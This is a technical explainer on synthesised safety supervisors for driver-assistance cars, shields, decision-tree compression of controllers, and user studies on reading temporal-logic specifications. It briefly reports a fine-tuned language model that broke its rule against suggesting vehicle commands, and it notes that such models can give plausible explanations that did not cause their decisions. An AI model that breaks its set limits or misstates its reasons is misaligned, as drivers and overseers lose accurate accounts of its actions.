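The system could also add to the driver's steering and acceleration. In one scenario, a car travelling at 25 metres per second started 50 metres behind another travelling at 15. In the model, the assistance roughly halved the calculated probability of a crash, from 0.489 to 0.242. But a probability near one half is too high for real drivers, who would have 5 seconds to avoid the collision. The numbers are better evidence that the method can compare designs than that either probability is realistic.

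Designers also supplied the structure of the 2025 supervisor. They wrote its three modes into Control before running the synthesis in UPPAAL, and the modes are easy to read because people chose and named them. Synthesis then showed that a winning strategy exists within that structure and computed an action for each state. This is a useful check, because UPPAAL would have reported failure if the permitted braking had been too weak for the modelled situation. But it is not evidence that synthesis produces readable modes by itself.

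### A tool for early design

Hajnorouzi and colleagues present the framework mainly as a way to work out, before anyone builds the system, what information the automation needs about the driver and what actions it must be able to take. An engineer starts with a set of actions for the automation and looks for a winning strategy. If there is none, she can give the automation more actions or refine the driver model to distinguish more situations.

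For example, an engineer might begin with a car that can only issue hints. If the modelled driver sometimes ignores the hints and crashes, no winning strategy exists. The engineer could then add braking, or keep the hints and add a camera that detects inattention early enough for a hint to work. Comparing these designs would show whether better sensing can replace stronger intervention. The 2025 study reports only one design, so it demonstrates the steps of the method but does not make this comparison.

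The method includes a safeguard against errors in the learned driver model. Engineers run the finished supervisor with the full ACT-R simulation, and if the car breaks the specification, they feed that run back to the learning algorithm. They then compute a new supervisor and repeat the test. Hajnorouzi and colleagues did not apply this loop in the case study and have no proof that it would finish, although engineers could stop it once the supervisor performed well enough.

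Even a completed loop would compare the learned machine only with another simulation. No human took part in the study, and Hajnorouzi and colleagues say that tests with people are needed to find out whether the learned behaviour resembles that of real drivers. They also point out that existing synthesis methods of this kind assume the supervisor can observe the driver's complete mental state, whereas a real car would have to infer her attention or workload from weak signals such as gaze.

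The 2024 paper described its method as giving "guidance rather than an implementable control strategy", because any model of the human mind is a coarse approximation. That description also fits the 2025 supervisor, although the phrase "correct-by-construction" in the later paper might suggest a stronger result.

Hajnorouzi and Fränzle presented the approach again in *UPPAAL Meets Cognitive Science and Learning*, at a conference in Greece in November 2025. They claim in the abstract that the resulting controllers ensure safety, progress and minimal unnecessary overrides, which goes further than the formula in the case study. Nobody appears to have published a follow-up in 2026 that runs the refinement loop or tests the supervisor with human drivers.

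## Why is synthesised logic said to be more interpretable than a learned controller?

Hajnorouzi and colleagues describe their three-mode supervisor as a blueprint for turning synthesised strategies into "interpretable supervisory control logic". The phrase does not specify who would interpret the logic, or for what purpose. An engineer may find a controller easy to check while the driver finds it confusing, so the claim needs to be split by interpreter and purpose before anyone can test it.

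### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Suppose a car brakes although its driver is pressing the accelerator. People could want to understand this in four different ways.

| Meaning | Typical question | Who mainly needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next action | Will the car brake if I get any closer? | Driver |
| Tracing a past action to a rule | Which condition made it brake, and what had the sensors reported? | Crash investigator, engineer |
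| Checking the whole controller against a requirement | Can it ever fail to brake when it should? | Engineer, regulator |
| Explaining an action to the driver | Why did it brake just now? | Driver |

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard on the transparency of autonomous systems that makes similar distinctions. IEEE, an engineering body, has since ratified the standard, according to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). Under the draft, a system's transparency is rated from 0 to 5 separately for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. A car could therefore score well for investigators but badly for drivers.

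These groups need different information. Investigators want a record of events and, ideally, of the car's internal decisions, like the data an aircraft's flight recorder keeps. Certifiers need at least a technical specification and evidence of how the designer tested the system against it. Drivers need something much simpler, and *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021) warns that some algorithms produce explanations lay users may not understand.

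Some questions cannot be answered by inspecting the controller. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) gives the example of robotaxis that keep failing to yield to a human operator in certain places. Investigators may need to know why the developers included or changed particular training data, which they can learn only from the company's records.

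### The argument for synthesised logic

The case for calling synthesised logic more interpretable rests on four premises:

1. Synthesised logic has named states and explicit conditions for moving between them.
2. Engineers have written down its requirements.
3. A proof guarantees its behaviour in a model.
4. A neural network has none of these by default.

Named states help people predict what a car will do and trace why it did it. A driver can learn that her car warns her at one gap to the car ahead and brakes at a shorter one. An investigator can read in a log that the car entered intervention mode because the time to collision fell below a threshold.

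But in the UPPAAL case study, the designers supplied those names, and the computed strategy is much harder to read. It assigns an action to every reachable state, and each state includes the condition of six components, as well as clocks, positions, speeds and accelerations.

Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), who work on shields, make this criticism in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A shield is a supervisor that blocks a learning system's unsafe actions, typically using a large lookup table of the actions allowed in each state. An engineer can look up whether the car may hold its speed in a given state, but not why. Rieder and colleagues consider shields almost as hard to understand as the networks they supervise.

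A common remedy is to convert the table into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. This works poorly for maximally permissive supervisors, which are harder to summarise because they leave the driver the most freedom. If the driver has three possible moves, a controller that picks one move has three possible answers in each state, while a supervisor that permits at least one has seven possible sets of moves. The tree has to distinguish all seven, so it tends to grow large.

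Rieder and colleagues split the explanation into layers instead. In their example, a vehicle is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and someone asks why the vehicle may not keep its speed. One tree classifies the situation as critical because the distance of 4 metres is between 3 and 10, meaning that some actions are too risky. Another shows that only braking is safe below 5 metres. A third shows that if the vehicle kept its speed, it would reach position 5, and from there even braking would end in a collision within two steps.

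These trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shields. They also come from the same model as the shield, so they show the actual reasons for the veto. This is good evidence that engineers can make synthesised logic explainable, though here they needed an extra method to do it.

### Requirements and guarantees

Written requirements are most useful to engineers and regulators, who can read them and spot what is missing. For example, anyone who knows the notation can see that the formula in the UPPAAL case study does not include headway. No one could find such an omission by reading a neural network's parameters.

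An engineer can, however, write the same requirement for a car driven by a neural network. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) recommends specifying that the whole car must keep a minimum distance from other objects, without specifying anything about its learned parts. But synthesis cannot start without written requirements, whereas developers can train a network on examples without ever stating what it must not do.

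Synthesis can also make assumptions explicit. Seshia and colleagues suggested that a car monitor the assumptions behind its guarantee while it drives, and translate them into terms people understand. For example, the car could warn the driver that it can no longer guarantee a safe stop because the lorry behind is too close. They reported that researchers had extracted such assumptions only in simple cases.

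With a guarantee, people know what the controller will never do, as long as the world matches the model, but they may still not understand what it will do or why. For example, an algorithm might prove that a table of actions is safe for the earlier model with 160,000 combinations of gap and speeds. An engineer could rely on that proof without understanding any entry in the table, and the driver might have no idea when the car will brake.

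A readable controller can be unsafe, just as a provably safe one can be unreadable. For example, the rule "brake when the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds" is easy to understand, but it misses tailgating.

Nobody can read a neural network directly. The larger language models discussed below have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and an engineer cannot pick out a single parameter that represents the gap to the lorry. Drivers, though, learn what a car tends to do from experience, not by reading its controller. They may find a network that steers smoothly and consistently easier to predict than a synthesised supervisor that does nothing until the last safe moment and then steers as hard as it is allowed.

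The argument is therefore much stronger for engineers, regulators and investigators, who can work from documents and logs, than for the driver, who has to predict what the car will do on the road.

### What learned controllers do better

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Its advantage is that engineers don't need to write a model of the car first. *Safety with Agency* (2025) describes a learned system that assists human drivers in a realistic racing simulator. A neural network learns by trial and error to score how safe an action is in a given state. While the person drives, the system uses those scores to limit commands that would bring the car too close to danger.

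In a user study, this assistance improved safety and satisfaction compared with no assistance, without reducing drivers' sense of control. Drivers also preferred it to a conventional safety filter on control, comfort and satisfaction. These results come from human drivers, while most of the synthesised supervisors described so far have run only with simulated ones. They show that drivers can like a filter whose inner workings they cannot read, but not that drivers could predict what it would do.

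End-to-end driving networks turn camera images directly into a planned path or control commands. They can use details that a model based on a gap and two speeds leaves out, such as a cyclist glancing over her shoulder. Some also produce text. *MILD* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) cites DriveGPT4, which predicts control signals from video and written questions, and LC-LLM, which predicts lane changes and explains them in words.

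MILD mediates between the driver and the car's assistance systems, but the driver keeps authority over the car. Every two seconds, one model summarises a ten-second window of camera footage of the cabin and the road. A language model then uses the summary, traffic rules and the driver's preferences to suggest actions, such as leaving a longer following gap or issuing a warning.

In one test case, an anxious driver was parking in dense traffic. Her profile listed a preference for assertive driving, a dislike of noise and a tendency to get motion sickness. MILD advised caution about the surrounding gaps despite her preference, and reduced repeated sound alerts. An engineer could build a synthesised supervisor that did this, but would have to define every preference and every conflict between preferences in advance.

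Wang and colleagues asked 20 drivers to rate how clearly suggestions stated their reasons, on a scale from 1 to 5. In scenes where the driver's emotion or behaviour was the problem, the average score was 4.75, but it fell to 2.42 when the researchers hid the information about the driver from the language model. A high score doesn't mean that the stated reasons produced the suggestion or that drivers would know what to expect next time.

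MILD is also too slow for emergencies, so Wang and colleagues leave collision avoidance to other systems. In the slowest 5 per cent of cases, it took more than 1.54 seconds to respond, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 46 metres in that time.

The reported results for MILD also show that a model can break rules it was trained to follow. MILD must never suggest throttle, brake or steering commands, but after ordinary fine-tuning, about 8 per cent of one version's suggestions on real driving data contained them. Further training on the constraints cut this to 0.35 per cent. At one suggestion every two seconds, that would still be about six prohibited suggestions an hour. A simple filter that rejects any suggestion containing such a command could remove the rest.

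*SAFe-Copilot* (2025) gives a similar model more influence. When the driver intervenes, the model, which handles both images and text, weighs her apparent intention against the automation's plan and merges the two at the level of goals. This could avoid the failure in which averaging two opposite swerves sends the car straight into an obstacle. Correct explanations also matter more here, because the model affects where the car goes.

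### Making a learned controller easier to understand

Developers of learned controllers can respond in several ways to the criticism that their systems are opaque. One is to extract a decision tree from the trained network. They run the network in many situations, record its outputs, and train a tree to reproduce them. Rieder and colleagues cite several projects of this kind.

The tree only imitates the network, however. If it agrees with the network in 99 per cent of decisions and the car makes ten decisions a second, the two disagree about six times a minute. Those disagreements may fall in the rare, dangerous situations that matter most. Developers could make the explanation exact by letting the tree drive instead of the network, but the car may then drive less well. A tree also needs readable inputs, such as the gap in metres rather than the brightness of individual pixels.

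Developers can also try to formally verify the network itself. For a small network whose only inputs are the gap and the closing speed, an engineer might check whether it always brakes when the gap is below 15.6 metres and the closing speed is 15 metres per second.

A network that takes camera images is much harder to verify, because someone has to define every image that shows a lorry 15 metres ahead. Seshia and colleagues also point out that a network may change as it learns, and that alterations too small for people to notice can make it misclassify an image. They wrote in 2017, so they may overstate the difficulty today. But even a successful proof would only help people check the network and would not help a driver understand why the car braked.

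The easiest reply is to have the system explain its actions afterwards, as MILD does, but a language model can write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision. The draft IEEE standard counts information as transparent only if it is honest and relevant to the causes of the action. Winfield and colleagues note that an explanation does not necessarily make a system's actions completely transparent.

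Developers can test for this by changing the stated reason and seeing whether the decision changes. If the stated reason for slowing down is rain, the car should behave differently when they remove only the rain from the input. The MILD experiment included a partial version of this test, in which the information about the driver was hidden from the model. The suggestions got worse, so the model was using that information, but the test did not check individual explanations.

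False explanations are especially risky in shared control because the driver acts on them. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, warns that plausible wording can change a driver's confidence without changing what the system can do. "Please look ahead" and "you can continue reading" give the driver different responsibilities, and a paraphrase could turn a cautious statement into permission. Feng therefore calls for separate evidence that a message matches the car's behaviour, that the driver understands it, and that she relies on the car appropriately.

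### Checking a controller without understanding it

Engineers can use learning and synthesis together. A network or a person drives, and a small synthesised supervisor sits between that driver and the car. Researchers call this shielding or runtime assurance, depending on the design.

*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) defines two kinds of shield. A pre-shield removes unsafe actions before the controller chooses, and a post-shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if necessary. In the original three-cell example, a pre-shield at gap 2 would allow only holding and backing off. A post-shield would let the controller select closing in, then replace it with one of those two actions. If a maximally permissive strategy exists, it can serve directly as a pre-shield and also determines which actions a post-shield should replace.

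Post-shields are a more natural choice than pre-shields for a human driver, who can press any pedal at any time. A pre-shield would have to disable the accelerator or lock the steering before the driver used it.

Shields should also interfere as little as possible. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) includes a proof that its shields block an action only if, in the model, the surroundings could force a violation after it.

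The post-shield also needs a rule for choosing the replacement. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) uses the closest safe command:

chosen command = the safe command u that minimises |proposed command − u|

In the earlier example of a broken-down car, the driver has to steer at least 3 degrees left or right. If she steers 1 degree left, the shield steers 3 degrees left, which keeps to the side she chose. But if she wavers from 0.1 degrees left to 0.1 degrees right, the shield jumps from 3 degrees left to 3 degrees right. The rule is easy to state and trace, yet it could produce a violent swerve that no driver would expect.

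### A human driver under supervision

Abate, Feron and Coogan (2019), in *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications*, tested a supervisor with a human driver on a one-tenth-scale racing car. They treated the driver as they would any controller that nobody can verify in advance. Their design has a backup controller that can keep the car safe and a mechanism that passes on or withholds the driver's commands.

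The task came from the film *Back to the Future*. The car had to be travelling faster than 2 metres per second when it passed a "clock tower" 2.54 metres from the start. They wrote this as

(¬Tower) U (Tower ∧ Fast)

where U means "until". An algorithm can turn such a formula into a small finite-state machine, called a monitor, which detects when the car has broken the rule. The backup controller could brake the car to a stop before the tower as long as

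speed ≤ 1.66 − 0.69 × distance travelled

One metre from the start, for example, the car could still stop at speeds up to 0.97 metres per second. Above that speed, the mechanism let the driver continue only if her planned commands would take the car past the tower fast enough or return it to a state from which it could stop.

Drivers don't state their plans in advance, so Abate and colleagues delayed the driver's commands by 250 milliseconds and treated the queued commands as the plan. In the run they describe, the driver first sent commands that would reach the required speed, and the car passed the point after which it could no longer stop. The driver then sent commands that might have taken the car past the tower too slowly. The mechanism rejected these and replayed the earlier, safe commands from its memory, and the car passed the tower fast enough.

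The experiment shows that a supervisor can check a human without a model of how she thinks. But it was a single demonstration with a simple rule, and the 250-millisecond delay would be a serious problem in a real car, which travels 7.5 metres in that time at motorway speed. The basic design also never returns control to the driver after a fault, although Abate and colleagues mention that a designer could allow it.

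The formula also shows why written requirements are useful, since a reader can find a mismatch with the design in one line of logic. In standard temporal logic, U ("until") requires the car to pass the tower eventually, so a backup controller that stops the car before the tower and keeps it there would violate the requirement. The "weak until" in the UPPAAL case study would have matched the design. However, reading the formula would not prepare a driver for a car that maintains its speed when she tries to slow down.

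*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a simulated car with a separate shield for each nearby pedestrian. The car may take only the actions that every shield allows. This keeps each shield small and lets an engineer trace a blocked action to a particular pedestrian. But if one shield allows only braking and another allows only holding speed, no action remains, and the design does not define what the car does then. An engineer who understands every shield therefore still can't predict the car's behaviour when the shields conflict.

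Some newer shields are partly learned. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the model from data and updates the shield as more data arrives. This helps when engineers have no accurate model, but a shield based on a poor estimate may allow dangerous actions. Engineers would also have to check the shield again after each update.

Shielding makes only the shield's vetoes understandable. If a shield changes 1 per cent of a network's commands, the other 99 per cent remain as hard to explain as they were without it. This is less of a problem when the shield supervises a human driver, who usually knows why she chose her commands. The case for a synthesised supervisor is therefore stronger in shared control than in full automation.

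### Where the supervisor gets its information

A supervisor that acts on the gap to an obstacle needs a measurement of that gap, which in many cars comes from a neural network that processes camera images. Even if the supervisor's rules are simple, its inputs then come from a system that is hard to interpret.

Synthesis cannot easily replace that network. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification for a module that distinguishes people from other objects would look like. An engineer can define a safe distance from a pedestrian much more easily than the appearance of every possible pedestrian.

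After fine-tuning, the best version of MILD's perception model listed exactly the right set of relevant objects in about 60 per cent of the test scenes. A supervisor that relied on this model would therefore often base its decisions on an incorrect list. A dedicated obstacle detector may do much better, since MILD uses a general model that describes scenes in words.

An engineer can allow for small measurement errors by adding a safety margin. If only braking is safe below 5 metres and the measured distance may be 2 metres too long, the supervisor should require braking whenever the measured distance is below 7 metres. A margin doesn't help when the network misses an object completely. In a situation like the Jiangxi crash, Rieder and colleagues' method could produce the explanation that every action was safe because there was no obstacle ahead. An investigator could trace that explanation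 to a rule and find that the supervisor had applied it correctly, but would still have to find out why the car had not detected the trailer.

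## Can people read and check synthesised logic?

An investigator can trace a supervisor's decision to a rule only if the rules are short enough to read. Synthesis tools often produce lookup tables, which can be very large. *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) describes a safe controller that fills 418 megabytes and about 300,000 lines.

The table comes from a model of adaptive cruise control that Larsen and colleagues published in 2015. Each row gives the speeds of two cars, the distance between them, and what the following car may do next: slow down, keep its speed or accelerate. The tool dtControl 2.0 converts such tables into decision trees, in which every node is either a question or an answer. Ashok and colleagues compare several forms of the same controller.

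| Form | Size | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | About 300,000 lines | Too long to read |
| Binary decision diagram | 1,448 nodes | Each question concerns one binary digit of a speed or distance |
| Ordinary decision tree | 987 nodes | Still too large to explain |
| Tree with questions based on physics | 11 nodes | An expert has to supply the formulas |
| Tree that drops some safe actions | 3 nodes | The car slows to its minimum speed and never tries to follow closely |

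### From table to tree

The earlier example with cells of road shows how the conversion works. Suppose the gap can now be anything from 1 to 100 cells, and the lead car's braking still removes one cell. The supervisor's table then has 100 rows. At a gap of 1 cell, the driver must back off. At 2 cells, she may hold or back off, and at any larger gap she may also close in.

The algorithm builds the tree as follows:

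1. If all the rows permit the same actions, write those actions down as an answer and stop.
2. Otherwise, choose a yes-or-no question that divides the rows into two groups.
3. Repeat both steps for each group.

To choose a question, the tool usually measures how mixed each group would be, using entropy:

entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of rows in the group that permit a particular set of actions, and the sum covers all the sets that occur. Entropy is zero when all the rows permit the same set. The tool averages the entropy of the two groups, weighted by their size, and picks the question with the lowest average.

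| Question | Average entropy afterwards |
|---|---|
| Is the gap more than 1? | 0.081 |
| Is the gap more than 2? | 0.020 |
| Is the gap more than 50? | 0.141 |

The tree therefore first checks whether the gap is more than 2. If it is, the driver may make any move. If not, the tree checks whether the gap is more than 1, which separates the last two rows, so two checks with three possible results replace the 100 rows.

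A dtControl tree reproduces every row of the table exactly, unlike the trees that imitate neural networks, so a safety proof for the table also covers the tree. The tree may not be the smallest possible, because finding the smallest one is too slow for large tables.

The tool can also stop earlier, as soon as all the rows in a group have at least one action in common. In the example, all 100 rows permit backing off, so the tree shrinks to one instruction, "back off". This is still safe, but the driver loses every choice that the maximally permissive supervisor gave her. The three-node cruise controller is small for the same reason. Stopping early can also break a requirement to reach a destination, because if a state permits both waiting and driving on, the shortened tree may keep only waiting.

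The 11-node tree avoids this loss by asking better questions. Ashok and colleagues derived them from the standard equation for the distance between two cars:

new gap = gap + (v_front − v_own) × t + ½ × (a_front − a_own) × t²

Here v stands for speed, a for acceleration and t for time. The tree assumes the worst case, in which the car in front brakes as hard as the model allows. It checks whether the following car could accelerate for one step, brake from then on, and still keep a minimum distance. If so, accelerating is safe. If not, it runs the same check for keeping the current speed.

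Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second behind another travelling at 8. Each step lasts one second, and both cars can change speed by 2 metres per second in each step. The lowest speed in the model is −6 metres per second, so both cars end up reversing.

| Action during the next second | Gap needed on top of the minimum distance |
|---|---|
| Accelerate | 49 m |
| Keep the same speed | 31 m |
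| Slow down | 15 m |

With 40 metres to spare, the car may keep its speed or slow down, but it may not accelerate. An engineer can follow this reasoning without reading the 300,000 lines, and would probably notice that the cars can reverse. Ashok and colleagues report that the tree helped them find a bug in the original model, but they had built the tool and derived the formulas themselves, so other readers might find the tree harder to follow.

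Their paper also contains a mistake of the kind that readable logic is supposed to prevent. In a small example, they follow a tree to an answer that allows the car to slow down or keep its speed, but not to accelerate. They then conclude that the car may also accelerate, which is probably an editing slip.

Some controllers stay too large for anyone to read, whatever the tool does. For a truck with a trailer, the smallest tree had 31,499 nodes, even with some of the safe actions dropped, and the binary decision diagram had 18,186.

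### Merging branches

A decision tree often repeats the same series of questions in several branches. In *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025) remove this repetition by using diagrams that store each repeated part once and let several branches lead to it. The diagrams keep the tree's readable questions, such as "is the speed more than 19?"

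Merging is possible only if every route through the diagram checks conditions in the same order. This can create contradictory routes, such as one where the temperature is at most 19 but not at most 20. The software removes these, tries different orders, and simplifies the diagram further by ignoring states that the original table doesn't cover.

The cruise controller's diagram was only slightly smaller than its tree, with 476 questions rather than 493. Chakraborty and colleagues count only questions, which excludes the 494 answers that make up the rest of the tree's 987 nodes. The reduction was much larger for a traffic controller with 16.6 million states, from 6,286 questions to 2,350. Across 25 controllers, the diagrams were 16 per cent smaller than the trees on average, though several were larger.

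Chakraborty and colleagues argue that merging makes a controller easier to understand, much as programmers find code easier to follow without duplication. That is plausible, but merging also makes individual decisions harder to trace. An investigator reading a tree can see exactly which conditions produced an answer, because only one route leads to it. In a merged diagram, several routes can lead to the same answer, so she also has to know which one the controller took.

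### Giving up some performance

Much of a large tree may deal with situations that hardly ever occur. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, present a tool that leaves some of these out. It works on Markov decision processes, like the earlier model of the drone operator. The user chooses the largest acceptable loss of performance, ε, and the tool looks for a small tree that satisfies

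|value of the tree − best possible value| ≤ ε

The value may be, for example, the probability of reaching a goal safely. The tool first calculates the best possible value and discards states where the choice of action makes little or no difference. It then builds a tree, sometimes with shortcuts that might reduce performance too much, and calculates the value the tree achieves. If the loss exceeds ε, it tries again with fewer shortcuts.

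Kinská and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a hillside that has to reach a place that needs repair without hitting obstacles. Each time it tries to move, it has a 10 per cent chance of sliding south instead. The older dtControl needed 33 nodes to represent the best controller. Removing irrelevant states cut this to 21 without any loss, and allowing a loss of 0.001 cut it to five. The remaining rule is to go up to the top edge, then go right until reaching the side, then go down.

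They tested the tool on 38 standard problems and treated a tree of up to 15 nodes as small enough to explain. It produced trees of that size for 15 problems with no loss allowed, 28 with a loss of one in a million, and 30 with a loss of 0.01. On 23 of the problems, its trees were at most half the size of those from dtNESt, a rival tool from 2025.

Some of the largest reductions came from problems where there was little to decide. In one problem, where several processes compete for a shared resource, the older tool used 171,373 nodes, while the new one needed only one because every choice was equally good.

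A loss that seems small could be unacceptable in a car. Suppose the best controller completes 99.9 per cent of journeys without a crash. With ε at 0.01, the simplified controller may complete only 98.9 per cent, so crashes could rise from 1 to 11 in every 1,000 journeys. With ε at one in a million, crashes could rise only from 1,000 to 1,001 in every million journeys.

The simplified tree is also least informative about rare situations, which are often the ones a crash investigator has to explain. If the tree gives an action that isn't available, the controller picks an available one at random. Because the tree gives only one action each time, it suits full automation better than a supervisor meant to leave the driver a choice.

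### Simple by which measure?

Researchers who study synthesis often measure a strategy's complexity by how much memory it needs, counted as the number of states in a finite-state machine that carries it out. Randour (2025) argues in *Simplicity Lies in the Eye of the Beholder* that this idea of simplicity comes partly from the choice to represent strategies as such machines.

The cruise controller acts only on the current speeds and distance, so it needs no memory and counts as simple by this measure, despite its 300,000 lines. The earlier machine with the states Monitor, Warn and Brake has to store its current state, so it counts as more complex, although most people could learn it in a few minutes.

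Counting nodes has a similar weakness, because a question in the 11-node tree may contain a whole calculation of stopping distances, while each question in the merged diagrams compares one number with a constant. Kinská and colleagues acknowledge that a tree's questions, as well as its size, affect how easily people understand it. Randour notes that there is still no theory of complexity that is independent of the representation. A smaller tree may well be easier to read, but finding out requires testing it with readers.

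### Judging whether a specification is safe

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested readers on specifications instead of controllers. The specifications were in signal temporal logic, which adds measurements and time limits to temporal logic. For example, □[0,10] (gap > 15) means that the gap stays above 15 metres for the next ten seconds.

The 62 participants were adults from a pool of volunteers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and members of research groups that use formal methods. They learned the rules of capture the flag on a grid, where the blue team had to avoid stationary red players, reach a flag and bring it home. After some practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 specifications, drawn at random from 60.

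For each one, they had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game. They could answer that the specification was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan could satisfy it and still lose. Engineers face a similar question when they check a requirement for a car, such as the UPPAAL formula that a stationary car could satisfy.

On average, participants got 45 per cent right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among the three answers would give about 33 per cent. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have given about 50 per cent.

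Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. This pattern is more worrying than their average accuracy. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. To reject a specification, they had to look for a plan that satisfied it but still let the blue team lose.

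Participants saw the specifications as formulas, as indented English text, and as decision trees. They tended to prefer the text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. The experiment might have missed a small difference, but its results don't support the common assumption that decision trees are inherently easy to interpret.

The length and nesting of the specifications had no significant effect either. The specifications were all fairly short, at 17 to 49 symbols, so the experiment can't show how people would cope with the much longer ones a car might need.

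People more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28 and their scores varied widely. The 13 who rated themselves as familiar were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. So an engineer's confidence in her own reading is a poor guide to whether a specification is safe.

Siu and colleagues also found 25 papers, published between 2012 and 2022, that described formal specifications as interpretable by people. Three cited relevant social science research, but none had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors. The newer papers on diagrams and trees, by Chakraborty and colleagues and by Kinská and colleagues, measure size but don't test readers either.

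### How trained readers misread temporal logic

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied people who already knew some temporal logic. The researchers got the idea for the study after two of them attended a talk in which a roboticist made a mistake while introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

They collected likely misunderstandings from 90 students on a logic course. They then asked two later groups of students and a group of researchers to translate between formulas and English in both directions.

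| Group | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing one |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

All three groups made roughly twice as many mistakes when writing as when reading. This matters for synthesis because someone has to write the specification, and the algorithm will follow it exactly.

The most common mistake in writing was to leave out "always". Suppose an engineer wants a car to brake whenever the gap is below 15 metres. She might write either of these:

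gap < 15 → brake

□ (gap < 15 → brake)

Without the □, the formula applies only to the first moment of the drive. If the car starts with a gap of 50 metres, the formula is true whatever happens later. A synthesis tool could then return a controller that never brakes, with a valid proof that it meets the specification.

People also had trouble with "until". About half of the 2021 students and nine of the 11 students in 2022 translated "x until y" as if y might never happen, although it must. The racing-car formula by Abate and colleagues had a similar mismatch with its backup controller. Some people made the opposite error and added a requirement that x stop as soon as y begins.

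Greenman and colleagues also asked people whether a sequence of states satisfied a formula. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed those answers, they found that people had done much better than in their own experiment. However, Greenman's participants all had some training, chose between two answers instead of three, and checked only one sequence at a time, whereas Siu's had to consider every plan that a specification allowed.

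### What carries over to vehicles

Neither experiment tested drivers, who would never see a temporal-logic formula, so the results are more relevant to engineers and regulators. Siu and colleagues warn against applying their figures directly to real systems, because their participants were new to the task and had little to lose by getting it wrong. An engineer who has worked on one car for months would know far more about how it might fail.

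Even so, the experiments weaken the argument that readers of written requirements can spot what is missing. A reader who thinks to look for headway in the UPPAAL formula can easily see that it is absent. The capture-the-flag players mostly failed at the earlier step of imagining how a plan could obey the specification and still go wrong.

A verification tool can help by searching for a run of the model that satisfies the specification but ends in a crash. It doesn't stop at the first run without a crash, as long as the engineer has defined a crash correctly. The UPPAAL formula fails to do this if its positions mark the front bumpers.

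Siu and colleagues suggest other aids. Engineers could compare several specifications and choose the valid one, which might make them less likely to approve whatever they are shown. They could also look at example runs alongside the formula, or train in finding ways to break rules, as auditors do.

A small machine with named modes should be easier to read than the specifications in these experiments. An engineer can predict what the Monitor, Warn and Brake machine will do next from its current state and the time to collision alone. This task is closer to checking a single sequence, which people did fairly well. Checking that the machine always brakes in time is harder, because the engineer has to consider every sequence of readings.

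For example, suppose the machine changes state at most once per reading, and a slower car cuts in 18 metres ahead with a closing speed of 15 metres per second. The time to collision is now 1.2 seconds, below the braking threshold of 1.5. But the machine is in Monitor, where its only rule leads to Warn, so it sounds the chime and cannot brake until the next reading.

With the same braking as before, the car needs 14.1 metres to lose its closing speed. It has enough room if the readings come every tenth of a second, because 16.5 metres remain when it brakes, but if they come every half second, only 10.5 metres remain and the cars collide. An engineer could find this by following the machine through two readings in a row, but would probably miss it by checking each rule separately.
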